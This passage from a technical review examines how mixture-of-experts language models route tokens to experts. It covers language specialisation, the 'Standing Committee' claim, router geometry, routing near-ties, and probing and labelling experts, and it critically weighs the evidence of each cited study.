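| Nemotron after further training | 0 | 1 (0.8%) | 127 (99.2%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B base | 28 (21.9%) | 44 (34.4%) | 56 (43.8%) |
| Qwen after further training | 22 (17.2%) | 19 (14.8%) | 87 (68.0%) |

The researchers averaged the index over all layers for each expert number, so each row adds up to 128, although the Qwen model has 48 × 128 = 6,144 routed experts and Nemotron, a model from Nvidia, has 2,944. By this count, 14.1 per cent of expert numbers in Nemotron lean towards Hebrew, and 56.2 per cent of those in Qwen lean towards one language or the other. These figures are not the proportion of experts with a language preference, because experts are numbered arbitrarily within each layer. A Hebrew-leaning expert 5 in one layer and an English-leaning expert 5 in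 the next can cancel out and count as shared.

A second measure, cosine similarity, avoids this problem by comparing the two languages' expert use within each layer before averaging. It is 1 when the two sets of frequencies are proportional and 0 when they have no expert in common. It averaged 0.724 in the Qwen base model and 0.818 in Nemotron, which supports the finding that Qwen separates the languages more. Further training on a mixture of 60 per cent Hebrew and 40 per cent English raised Nemotron's figure to 0.957, so an expert's association with a language is not fixed.

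Bar Joseph and colleagues also measured how widely each language spreads over the experts, using the entropy of the token shares:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Here pᵢ is expert i's share of the selections. Even use of n experts gives an entropy of log₂ n, so the maximum for 128 experts is 7 bits. In most layers of the Qwen base model, expert selection had an entropy of about 5.0 to 5.5 bits for both English and Hebrew, equivalent to even use of 32 to 45 experts. In the last layers, the entropy fell sharply for Hebrew but not for English. Japanese showed a similar drop, which suggests that the cause is scarce training data rather than something specific to Hebrew.

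Chen and colleagues used a stricter definition of specialisation on Qwen3-30B-A3B and analysed each layer separately. They ran 900 parallel reading-comprehension samples in each of ten languages and took the 15 most used experts per language in each layer. An expert counted as exclusive to a language if that language accounted for more than 40 per cent of the expert's frequency of use, summed across the ten languages. An even split would give 10 per cent. Exclusive experts were most common in the early and late layers and rare in the middle, where routing was also most similar across languages. In a separate comparison of 13 languages, related ones such as Russian and Ukrainian had similar routing in the final layer.

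They then masked the exclusive experts in five early, five middle or five late layers by setting their router scores to −10⁹, so that the router could not select them. They tested the model on school mathematics problems in eight languages. As a control, they also tested it in each language with the other languages' exclusive experts masked. Language consistency is a score for answering in the intended language.

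| Layers masked | Accuracy, own experts masked | Accuracy, others' masked | Consistency, own experts masked | Consistency, others' masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 84.5 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| Early | 73.1 | 83.3 | 92.0 | 90.9 |
| Middle | 83.6 | 84.2 | 90.6 | 90.9 |
| Late | 78.4 | 84.2 | 56.9 | 90.8 |

French shows the effect of late masking most clearly. Consistency fell from 88.0 to 3.6 while accuracy rose slightly, from 86.4 to 88.0, so the model could still solve the problems but mostly stopped answering in French. Masking the early experts reduced Swahili accuracy from 54.8 to 6.8 because the model often misread the questions.

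The control shows that masking just any group of exclusive experts does not do this much damage. It does not fully isolate the effect of exclusivity, because French text rarely uses the experts exclusive to Bengali and should lose little without them. A stricter control would mask shared experts that French uses as often as its exclusive ones. Even so, a failure in language that leaves the mathematics intact is better evidence of a distinct role than a general fall in accuracy would be.

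### The Standing Committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Specialization* that a small group of experts, which they call a Standing Committee, dominates routing whatever the subject. This is nearly the opposite of what Do and colleagues concluded. They examined OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU into nine domains, such as mathematics, humanities, and business and law.

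For each question, the researchers recorded the router's probabilities at the last token of the prompt, then averaged them over each domain. An expert became a candidate for a layer's committee if it ranked in the top k in more than 80 per cent of domains, which means at least eight of the nine. The researchers then compared the candidates on two measures, preferring a high average rank and low variation in rank. They dropped any candidate if another was at least as good on both measures and better on one, and the rest formed the committee.

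The domains shared most of their top experts. The table also includes the overlap expected if k experts were picked at random, and a baseline for the Gini coefficient.

| Model | E | k | Mean overlap | Random overlap | Gini | 1 − k/E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 0.874 | 0.07 | 0.896 | 0.875 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 0.867 | 0.05 | 0.921 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0.867 | 0.03 | 0.947 | 0.938 |

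An overlap of 0.87 with k = 8 means two domains typically share more than seven of their eight top experts. This is far above chance, so it reflects a real pattern in routing at that token.

The Gini coefficient adds much less. It measures inequality, from 0 when all experts receive the same weight to nearly 1 when one expert receives all of it. If k fixed experts share all the weight equally and the other E − k receive none, the coefficient is 1 − k/E. The reported values are only 0.009 to 0.021 above this baseline. The baseline is highest for the Qwen model, because 8 is a smaller fraction of 128 than of 64, yet Wang and colleagues interpret that model's high value as a sign that larger pools of experts amplify the dominance of a few.

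The same arithmetic explains most of the committees' weight. In the layers the paper presents as representative, committees of 2 to 5 experts receive up to 70.5 per cent of the routing weight. If the weight were spread evenly over k experts, a committee of c of them would receive c/k of it.

| Model and layer | Committee size | Reported weight | c/k |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 3 | 4 | 66.3% | 66.7% |
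| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 19 | 4 | 70.5% | 66.7% |
| OLMoE, 8 | 2 | 29.7% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 33 | 5 | 67.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 46 | 3 | 50.9% | 37.5% |

Only the last of these is well above the baseline. In the others, the committee is hardly more influential than any other group of the same size within a fixed top k. The striking result is how little the top k changes across subjects, which the overlap already showed.

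### One token per question

If every prompt ends with the same word, such as "Answer:", the router receives the same last token in every domain, just before the model names an option. Similar routing at that token could reflect the shared format and task and reveal little about the routing of legal or chemical terms earlier in the question.

The load is far less concentrated over all the tokens of a passage than at the last token of an MMLU question. Using text in a single language, Bar Joseph and colleagues found an entropy of 5.0 to 5.5 bits in most layers of the base version of the same Qwen model, compared with the 3 bits that eight equally used experts would have.

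Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis on text without a question format. They ran DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 passages from C4, a large collection of web text, in ten languages sorted into four groups. They again found committees of 1 to 4 experts that held 12 to 66 per cent of the weight.

However, the web-text committees mostly have different members. In the 14 layers for which the paper lists them, they have 28 members, and only 8 of those also belong to the MMLU committee for the same layer. Random committees of the same sizes would have about one member in common, so some experts seem to be widely used. The C4 analysis covers only one model, groups the text by language instead of subject, and reports no overlap values. It shows that small committees can appear without a multiple-choice format, but not whether law and chemistry share experts over whole passages.

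Committee membership also depends on k, the number of experts the router selects for each token. When Wang and colleagues ran OLMoE with k = 6 instead of 8, 39 per cent of the original members remained. With k = 4, 17 per cent remained, and with k = 12 or 16, fewer than 30 per cent did.

They assign the committee a role in reasoning and grammar because words such as "Which", "What" and "the" repeatedly reach the same members in at least three of nine domains. That is a loose criterion, and a common word may reach the same members simply because its hidden states are similar across subjects. They also suggest that load-balancing losses may work against the model's natural tendency to centralise. They trained no models to test this, and Roller and colleagues' experiment without a balancing penalty is evidence against it.

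### Masking the committee

Wang and colleagues tested whether the committees matter by suppressing each committee's members in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time and renormalising the remaining weights. The table shows some of the 11 layers they tested, with the share of MMLU questions in each category.

| Layer masked | Experts masked | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
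| 2 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 21 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 26 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.38 |

Masking experts in the three highlighted layers (2, 10 and 26) reduced the share of correct answers from 0.39 to between 0.03 and 0.12. The damage has little to do with the number of experts masked, as masking one in layer 10 did more harm than masking four in layer 3.

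These errors don't look like a simple loss of knowledge. MMLU questions have four options, so a model guessing at random would get about 25 per cent right. With layer 26 masked, the model answered 62 per cent of the questions and got only about 5 per cent of those right, so many of the responses scored as wrong were probably not ordinary guesses. The masking may have disrupted the model's ability to answer in the expected form, in which case the scores don't measure how much it still knew.

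Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically compare this with masking random experts, or non-committee experts that the router uses as often. Masking random experts would be a weak comparison, because most of them receive little weight on a given question and removing them should have little effect. A more informative test would remove non-committee experts that together receive about as much weight as the committee in the same layer. If that caused the same collapse, the loss of heavily used experts would explain it, and committee membership would have no special importance.

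## Finding out why a token goes to an expert

Counting tokens shows where the router sends them but not why. The router multiplies the hidden state by a matrix and picks the experts with the highest scores, so explaining its choice requires knowing what the hidden state contains and which parts of it affect the scores. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, by Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, builds on this to argue that tokens reach the same experts because their hidden states are similar. On this view, specialisation is a by-product of how the model arranges its hidden states, and it need not match any subject a person would name.

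### How hidden states limit the scores

Let W be the router matrix, with one row wᵢ for each expert. Two tokens with hidden states h₁ and h₂ get the scores Wh₁ and Wh₂. Because the router is linear, the difference between those scores is W(h₁ − h₂). Wang and colleagues split h₁ − h₂ into a part that lies along the main directions of the hidden states (those that account for most of their size in a sample of text) and a remainder. If Π keeps the main directions and removes the rest, then

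$$\|Wh_1 - Wh_2\| \;\le\; \|W\Pi\|\,\|\Pi(h_1-h_2)\| \;+\; \|W(I-\Pi)(h_1-h_2)\|$$

Double bars around a vector mean its length, and ‖WΠ‖ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a vector that lies in the main directions. In words, the distance between two tokens' scores is at most this factor times the distance between their hidden states in the main directions, plus whatever the minor directions contribute. If that contribution is small, similar hidden states must get similar scores.

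A small router shows what the bound does and does not guarantee. Suppose each hidden state has three numbers, k = 2, and the router's rows for the four experts are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (−1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, 0).

| Token | Hidden state | Scores | Selected experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1, 0) | 2, 1, −2, −1 | 1 and 2 |
| B | (2.1, 1, 0) | 2.1, 1, −2.1, −1 | 1 and 2 |
| C | (2, 1, 5) | 2, 1, −2, −1 | 1 and 2 |

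This router stretches vectors by a factor of at most √2, or about 1.41. If Π keeps all three directions, the remainder is zero. A and B are 0.1 apart, so their scores can differ by at most 0.14, and they do differ by that much. A and C are 5 apart, so the bound allows a difference of up to 7.1, but their scores are identical because every row has a zero in the third position.

### Different hidden states, same experts

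Tokens can use similar experts without having similar hidden states, as token C shows, although the paper's abstract calls similarity of hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use. The paper's own data show the same thing. Wang and colleagues compared all pairs of tokens in 16 web texts, using the middle layer of each of five models. Pairs with similar hidden states had similar scores. Pairs with very different hidden states had scores anywhere from similar to very different, so the plotted points form a triangle rather than a line. Wang and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that different hidden states can activate similar experts.

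Far more directions have no effect on a real router's scores than on the toy one's. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) splits each hidden state exactly into a part that affects the router's scores and a part that cannot. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues, 2026) also discards changes that raise or lower every score equally. For a layer with E experts, this leaves at most E − 1 directions that can affect which experts are chosen. In gpt-oss-20b, each hidden state has 2,880 numbers and each layer has 32 experts, so at most 31 of the 2,880 directions can change a layer's selection.

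The claim of necessity becomes roughly true if similarity means similarity in those few directions. But then it is little more than a restatement of how a linear router works, and it gives no information about what the directions represent. The experts that A and C share may also return quite different outputs for them, because each expert receives the whole hidden state, including the 5 in token C.

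Because the router is linear, tokens can also go to the same expert for unrelated reasons. If a hidden state is a sum of features, an expert's score is the sum of each feature's contribution, and different combinations of features can give the same score. *RouterInterp* (2026) looks for such features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite hidden states as a few active features from a large dictionary. The paper takes the 20 features that best predict each expert's selection, groups them by meaning, and finds them spread over many unrelated groups.

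### Similar scores, different experts

Sufficiency has a problem too, because the bound limits the distance between scores, but the layer chooses experts by ranking the scores. In the toy router, the hidden state (1.5, 0.01, 0) gives the scores 1.5, 0.01, −1.5 and −0.01, so experts 1 and 2 run. The state (1.5, −0.01, 0) is only 0.02 away, but experts 1 and 4 run. The second expert chosen has a weight of 0.18 in both cases, so the swap can matter.

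Labzin and colleagues prove a condition that rules this out. The selected set stays the same if every score changes by less than half the gap between the scores of the k-th expert and the next one. *ReMoE* (2026) proves the same for probabilities. For token A the gap is 2, so the set stays the same if every score changes by less than 1. In the example above the gap is only 0.02 and two scores change by 0.02, so the condition is not met.

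Experts' scores are nearly tied often enough that rounding differences between training and generation programs change many selections. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma and colleagues ran the same text through a training program and a generation program, using the same copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B. About 10 per cent of routing decisions differed, and 94 per cent of tokens got a different expert in at least one layer.

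Using more, smaller experts seems to make near-ties more common. Xin (2026), in *MoE Pretraining*, trained small models with 8 to 64 experts per layer, keeping total and active size fixed. Near-ties, where the gap was below 1 per cent of the spread of the scores, rose from 2.7 per cent of decisions with 8 experts to 23.3 per cent with 64.

Xin also trained a 16-expert model several times from the same starting parameters, on the same data in the same order, changing only how the work was divided between processors, which affects only rounding. The resulting models predicted text equally well, but 92 per cent of their routing decisions differed from those of the reference model. Each token used four experts, and a decision counted as different if even one of them changed. In the first 16 training steps, almost all the decisions that changed were near-ties. The differences then spread, because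 experts that receive different tokens learn different things. A token may therefore go to a given expert partly because of chance differences early in training, though these models were small, with at most 117 million parameters.

The minor directions in the bound also affect which experts are selected. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 1,200 main directions out of 2,048, the top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked one changed for more than 40 per cent of tokens. Some of those changes may only be swaps of rank within the selected set. Labzin and colleagues made a stricter comparison, using only as many main directions as there are directions that affect the router. The main directions recovered 41 to 80 per cent of the selected experts in four models, while the router's own directions recovered about 99 per cent or more. The largest differences between hidden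 states therefore predict routing only roughly, and they predict the experts near the cutoff poorly.

### Directions that all tokens share

Wang and colleagues have a second result, about how a balancing loss shapes the router. They write each token's hidden state as

$$h_t = \mu + \xi_t$$

where μ is the same for every token and the differences ξₜ average to zero. If μ gives some experts higher scores than others, it gives them an advantage on every token, which makes the loads uneven. The balancing loss should therefore train the router to give μ the same score for every expert.

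The proof uses a simplified loss, the squared distance between the experts' average probabilities and 1/E. When all scores are small, the softmax is almost linear, and each probability is about 1/E plus (score − average score)/E. Averaging over tokens removes ξₜ and leaves

$$L \approx \frac{1}{E^2}\sum_{i=1}^{E}\left(w_i\cdot\mu - m\right)^2$$

where m is the average of wᵢ · μ over the experts. With four experts to which μ gives the scores 0.2, 0, 0 and −0.2, the average probabilities are about 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, and the loss is 0.005. If μ adds 0.2 to every score, the loss is zero. The router can still respond to μ in that case, but the response has no effect on which experts run.

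The proof makes strong assumptions. It assumes scores small enough for the linear approximation, which give every expert a probability close to 1/E. A router that gives one of four experts a probability of 0.64 is well outside that range. The proof also assumes that the router is trained only for balance. Real training adds the prediction loss, which can reward the use of a shared direction, so Wang and colleagues expect only a partial effect.

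In gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing loss, the hidden states of different tokens become more alike with depth. After layer 11, however, the router's scores do not become much more alike, and the router responds less to the direction that the hidden states share. The router in Trinity-Mini, which was trained without a balancing loss, does not suppress the shared direction in this way.

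This fits the theory but does not isolate the cause. The two models also used different optimisers (the rules that turn errors into parameter updates), AdamW for gpt-oss-20b and Muon for Trinity-Mini. In addition, Trinity-Mini's hidden states do not become more alike with depth, so its router has less to suppress. DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight share an architecture and show the same contrast, but they too differ in both optimiser and balancing method. Training one architecture with all four combinations of optimiser and balancing method would separate the two effects.

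If the theory is right, it may explain why Qiu and colleagues found so little specialisation when they balanced loads within micro-batches. In a micro-batch that contains only code, every token shares the direction that marks the text as code. Balancing over that batch would train the router to ignore this direction, which it needs to send code to separate experts. Wang and colleagues offer a similar explanation, in which the shared direction changes from one small batch to the next, but they trained no models to test it.

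### The same word in different contexts

Hidden states combine a token's identity with its context, so the geometric account does not predict which of the two will decide the routing. *OpenMoE* (2024), a report on a family of early open models with 32 experts per layer, concludes that the token's identity decides it. Tokens such as "ed" and "an" went to a few fixed experts across many different sentences, which the report calls "context-independent specialization". One expert's most frequent tokens included "have", "has" and "had", and another's included "can", "will" and "would". An expert that seemed to prefer code and mathematics strongly preferred "=" and line breaks, which are common in both.

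These preferences formed early and stayed almost the same across training checkpoints, even after the developers cut the share of code in the data from 52 to 20 per cent and changed the training objective.

Wang and colleagues found less fixed routing in gpt-oss-20b. When they placed the word "apple" in an everyday sentence and in a coding context, it used largely the same experts in both in the first layer, but the overlap shrank in later layers. A six-token sentence placed in everyday and medical contexts gave similar results. They suggest that routing was more fixed in OpenMoE because the model had not trained for long enough. But *OpenMoE* reports the same fixed routing in DeepSeekMoE, though not in Mixtral, so OpenMoE's own training can't be the whole explanation. The choice of words may also matter, since "ed" does much the same grammatical job wherever it appears, while "apple" can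 mean a fruit or a company.

In *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) tested whether routing depends on a word's sense. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, with the same sense in some pairs and different senses in others. They asked each model to define the word and recorded which experts it selected. To compare models with different numbers of experts, they rescaled the overlap between the two selections in each pair so that 0 means chance and 1 means identical selection. DeepSeek-R1 selects 8 of 256 experts, so two random selections share 0.25 experts on average, and a pair that shares 4 scores (4 − 0.25)/(8 − 0.25) = 0.48.

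In DeepSeek-R1 and two Mixtral models, the overlap was lower when the senses differed, and the gap was largest in the middle layers. This is good evidence that routing depends on context, but weaker evidence that it depends on the word's meaning, because two sentences about river banks probably also have more similar topics and vocabulary than a sentence about a river bank and one about a savings bank.

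Older models show a weaker effect. Arnold, Fietta and Yesilbas (*Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context*, 2024) studied Switch Transformers, which have an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. They correlated how similarly two words are routed with how similar people rate the words. Adding the surrounding text raised the average correlation from 0.28 to 0.38 in the encoder but only from 0.21 to 0.23 in the decoder, the half that more closely resembles today's models. With 64 or 128 experts, however, the decoder gained about as much as the encoder did on average.

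Ye and colleagues offer a way to reconcile some of these results. They traced 500 uses of the colon through Qwen3-30B-A3B and found that colons in Python type annotations, before lists and in clock times took visibly different paths through the experts. Across six models, information about a token's identity, position and language lay mainly in the part of the hidden state that cannot affect routing. The part that can affect routing held the least of this information in the middle layers and more in the first and last. That agrees with Chen and colleagues, who found experts exclusive to one language mostly in early and late layers. However, the part that can affect routing is much smaller, at most 32 of 2,880 dimensions in gpt-oss-20b, so it would hold less of most kinds of information. Comparing it with a random part of the same size would be fairer.

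### Where routing departs from human categories

If similar hidden states lead to similar routing, we might expect two solutions to the same mathematics problem to use the same experts. Wang and colleagues tested this on solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition questions. Experts in different models do not correspond, so they compared solutions processed by the same sparse model and averaged the results over three such models. For each solution, they took the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80 per cent of selections, then measured the Jaccard overlap between sets.

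The routing of solutions to the same question by different authors overlapped by about 60 per cent, as did that of solutions to different questions by the same author. Repeated solutions to one question by one author overlapped far more. The way a model writes therefore seems to influence routing about as strongly as the problem it is solving.

Much of this overlap could arise by chance. If a layer used all its experts equally, each set would contain 80 per cent of them, and two random sets of that size would overlap by 0.64/0.96, or 67 per cent. If half the experts handled 80 per cent of the selections, random sets would overlap by only 33 per cent. The evidence therefore comes from comparing the three conditions. All the texts are competition mathematics, so the result does not show that mathematics and law share experts.

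Routing on a prompt can also fail to predict routing on the answer. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of requests in Ling-mini, an instruction-tuned model, such as explaining one concept in plain and in mathematical language, or solving competition problems in different languages. Within each pair, expert use was nearly identical while the model processed the prompts. During generation, it stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and the prompt routing did not indicate which pairs would diverge.

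This is less surprising than it sounds, because two requests that differ in a few words share most of their tokens, while their answers can differ from the first line. But it is a serious problem for studies that record routing only on prompts, such as the Standing Committee analysis.

In the most extreme case, the deep layers of gpt-oss-20b used nearly the same experts for a difficult exam question and an encyclopaedia passage about Wimbledon while the model processed them as prompts. The routing diverged as the model wrote its answer to the question.

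Wang and colleagues checked how far this went by removing experts. They used one handwritten paragraph to find the 12 most used of the 32 experts in each of the last layers, then removed the other 20. When they did this in two layers, the average loss on prompts from four unrelated topics rose by less than 10 per cent, but it rose substantially on texts that included the model's answers. Testing only prompts would have suggested that the removed experts hardly matter.

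They suggest that the deep layers are already preparing the output, which in gpt-oss-20b starts with the same few tokens and a stock phrase about what it needs to do. The similarity was weaker without chat formatting, which supports this explanation. ERNIE-4.5, which does not write out its reasoning, showed no comparable collapse. Other models showed one only when the researchers repeated the input up to 12 times.

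The paper's abstract describes this near-identical routing as occurring "especially in reasoning models", which is broader than the evidence supports. *DBES* (2026), a benchmark for expert specialisation, reports nearly the opposite for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, whose routing for different domains becomes more distinct with depth. In the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, routing for different domains becomes similar again in the final layer, except for medicine. Deep-layer routing evidently depends on the model, so a finding from gpt-oss-20b should not be assumed to hold for other models without testing them.

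### Shuffled text

The bound also suggests that a router might favour any one expert less strongly when the input is unusual. If a text's hidden states lie mostly in directions that the router responds to weakly, the experts' scores will be close together and none will get a high probability. Wang and colleagues tested this by shuffling or reversing the tokens in 16 web texts. The highest probability given to any expert was lower on average than for the original texts, and for reversed text they confirmed that the hidden states were less aligned with the router.

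They present this as a way to detect inputs unlike the training data, but the experiment does not show that much. Scrambled text is an easy case, and they do not report how often a threshold on router confidence would detect it or wrongly flag ordinary text. A harmful request or a question outside the model's knowledge can be fluent, and this test gives no evidence that the router would be less confident about it.

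## Describing what an expert computes

Knowing why a router chose an expert does not explain what the expert does with the token. An expert returns a vector of several thousand numbers, which a person cannot interpret by reading them. Researchers have three main ways to describe what an expert computes: they can test whether single neurons inside it respond to a known concept, have a language model label the expert from example texts, or train a sparse autoencoder to break vectors down into features.

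Studies using these methods disagree about what experts do. One concludes that each expert performs a narrow task, another that it serves a collection of unrelated features, and a third that it covers a recognisable subfield such as Java programming. They disagree in large part because the studies examined different tokens.

### Superposition in toy models

A feature is a property of the text that a model represents as a direction in its hidden states. One example is being inside a formula written in LaTeX, a markup language for mathematical documents. A network can store more features than its hidden states have dimensions, which is called superposition.

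For example, two numbers can hold three features if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, reading along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative values to zero leaves only the first feature. When the first two features are both present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so those two features are read at half strength. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. It also helps explain why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

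Sparse routing might reduce the need for this packing. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, trained tiny networks to compress 100 artificial features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. The dense network used all 20 numbers for every input. The sparse networks divided the 20 among 4, 10 or 20 experts and ran 1, 2 or 5 of them. Networks with more experts stored fewer features per number. But the dense network reconstructed its inputs more accurately than the sparse ones in every setting, although the gap shrank with more experts.

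The comparison does not isolate the effect of routing sparsity, because the fraction of experts active (k/E) stayed between 0.2 and 0.25 throughout. The measure of superposition is also uncertain for the larger networks. It averages over the experts using their router weights, then divides by k. If the weights sum to one, as the paper's definition implies, dividing by k understates superposition in networks that run two or five experts. The network with four experts and k = 1 is therefore the safest to compare with the dense one, and it showed less superposition.

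Chaudhari and colleagues also varied k/E in even smaller networks, where adding experts made the features cleaner. But each new expert also added parameters, so the features may have become cleaner only because they had more room. The researchers are unsure whether the results carry over to real language models.

### Probing a few neurons

A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a known concept from a network's internal activations. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) used probes to compare six sparse models with six dense ones on 58 concepts, covering parts of speech, LaTeX, computer code and simple properties of text such as whether a token contains a digit.

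For each concept, the researchers collected 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of it, and recorded the activation of every neuron. They then ranked the neurons by how much their average activation differed between examples and non-examples. Each probe used only the top 1, 2, 4 or more neurons, up to 64. The researchers trained it on three quarters of the tokens and tested it on the rest.

They scored it with F1, which combines precision (the share of tokens it flags that are real examples) and recall (the share of real examples it flags):

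$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If a probe does well with one neuron, that neuron tracks the concept closely, but if the probe needs dozens, the concept is spread over many neurons.

The sparse models often came close to their best score with a single neuron, while the dense models usually needed more. OLMoE did better than OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family with about the same total parameters but seven times as many active ones. Among the sparse models, Qwen3-30B-A3B had cleaner neurons than Mixtral, which routes less sparsely. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing, more than size, reduces superposition.

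### The best of several thousand experts

For each concept, however, the study reports only the best layer, and for a sparse model only the best expert in that layer. This gives sparse models many more chances to produce a high score.

| Model | k/E | Places to look | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (dense) | | 36 layers | 350,208 |
| OLMo-7B (dense) | | 32 layers | 352,256 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.25 | 256 experts | 3,670,016 |
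| OLMoE | 0.125 | 1,024 experts | 1,048,576 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0625 | 6,144 experts | 4,718,592 |

Among these three sparse models, those with sparser routing have more experts to choose from, so selection alone could produce some of the reported trend. OLMoE also has three times as many neurons as OLMo-7B, although their parameter counts are similar.

The experts' small test sets make this worse. The researchers tested each expert only on tokens that the router sent to it. An average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would get about 312 of the 5,000 tokens, which leaves 78 for testing. If every expert's probe had a true accuracy of 80 per cent, its measured accuracy on 78 tokens would typically be off by 4.5 points. The best of 6,144 experts would then score well above 90 per cent by chance. The best of 36 dense layers, each tested on 1,250 tokens, would gain only about 2 points by chance. This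 matters if the researchers picked the best performer using the same tokens that gave its score, and they describe no separate set for choosing it.

Testing only on routed tokens also makes the task easier. Suppose an expert receives a fifth of all the digits in a text and has a neuron that detects those digits perfectly. The neuron's F1 is 1 on the expert's tokens, but over the whole text its recall is 0.2 and its F1 is 0.33. A neuron in a dense model is scored on all the digits. If 90 per cent of the tokens reaching an expert are examples of the concept, a probe that labels every token as positive has an F1 of 0.95.

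A fairer test would choose the best expert on one set of tokens and score it on another. It would also test the dense model's neurons on the same restricted groups of tokens. The toy models make it plausible that the neurons in sparse models are cleaner, but we can't tell from the probing scores how much cleaner they are.

### Labels written by a language model

An expert could serve many purposes even if each of its neurons responded to only one concept. Each OLMoE expert has 1,024 neurons, which could respond to 1,024 unrelated concepts. Herbst and colleagues argue that the router prevents this by sending each expert a related set of tokens, so one description can cover the whole expert.

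To find these descriptions, they ran the models on 2 million tokens of text, cut into snippets of 32 tokens. For each token, they measured how much an expert changed the residual stream by multiplying the router weight by the length of the expert's output vector:

$$g_i\,\lVert \text{FFN}_i(h)\rVert$$

The researchers ranked the snippets by the largest value in each and kept the top 40 for every expert. For each expert, they gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview 20 of these snippets and the three tokens that the expert promoted most at each peak, and the model wrote a label of 3 to 12 words. They found the promoted tokens with the logit lens, which multiplies the expert's output by the matrix that normally turns the final hidden state into token scores.

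In a second step, Gemini tested the label by judging which of 20 snippets fitted it. Ten were more of the expert's top snippets, and ten came from other experts in the same layer. The researchers repeated this for every expert in 14 layers of three models. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, and those for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the sparsest of the three, often scored above 0.9.

One of the failed labels was too narrow. It described an OLMoE expert that responds to verbs following words such as "to" and "can". Gemini labelled the expert as predicting verbs of achievement and overcoming, because the examples included "defeat", "dominate" and "prevail". In the test, it accepted only one of the ten real snippets, because the others had ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call". It accepted none of the wrong snippets, so precision was 1, recall was 0.1 and F1 was 0.18.

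A label can also score well without distinguishing its expert from the others. In layer 4 of ERNIE-4.5, more than a dozen of the 64 labels use slightly different words to describe word fragments inside technical terms or proper names.

### From LaTeX brackets to narrow tasks

Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts are "fine-grained task experts" rather than specialists in broad subjects or simple detectors of particular tokens. Their clearest example is expert 17 in layer 15 of OLMoE, which promotes closing brackets in LaTeX formulas. The label for this expert received a perfect score of 1.0.

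They also measured specialisation without labels. They grouped OLMoE's vocabulary into clusters of similar tokens, then used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare each expert's mix of clusters with the average for its layer. They did this for the tokens that reach the expert, which gives its routing specialisation, and for the tokens its output promotes, which gives its functional specialisation.

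| Expert and label | Routing, 10 clusters | Routing, 5,000 clusters | Functional, 10 clusters | Functional, 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, expert 17: closing LaTeX brackets | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Layer 14, expert 59: rules of role-playing games | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Layer 9, expert 60: Asian and African names | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

The router sends the LaTeX expert nearly the same mix of tokens as the rest of its layer, but the expert promotes an unusual set of tokens. Counting the tokens that reach it would therefore miss most of what is unusual about it. The names expert, by contrast, receives distinctive input but promotes a wide variety of word fragments.

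The higher scores with 5,000 clusters are weaker evidence for narrow tasks over broad subjects than Herbst and colleagues suggest, because some of the increase is nearly automatic. Splitting categories more finely cannot lower this divergence when the small categories fit inside the large ones, as clusters of similar tokens roughly do. The ten large clusters also aren't subjects. One consists of word stems such as "analys" and "synth", so a low score on the ten clusters does not rule out an expert in biology.

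### Attribution without intervention

A label may describe where an expert is active without showing that the expert affects the prediction. Herbst and colleagues therefore took the labels of 30 OLMoE experts, had Gemini write 20 test cases from each label, and checked the cases by hand. Each case has a trigger, where the expert should run, and a target, which it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the second "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target.

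They measured the effect with direct logit attribution, which calculates how much of a target token's score comes directly from one expert. This works because the layers' outputs add up in the residual stream, so the score is also a sum, apart from a final rescaling that the method approximates.

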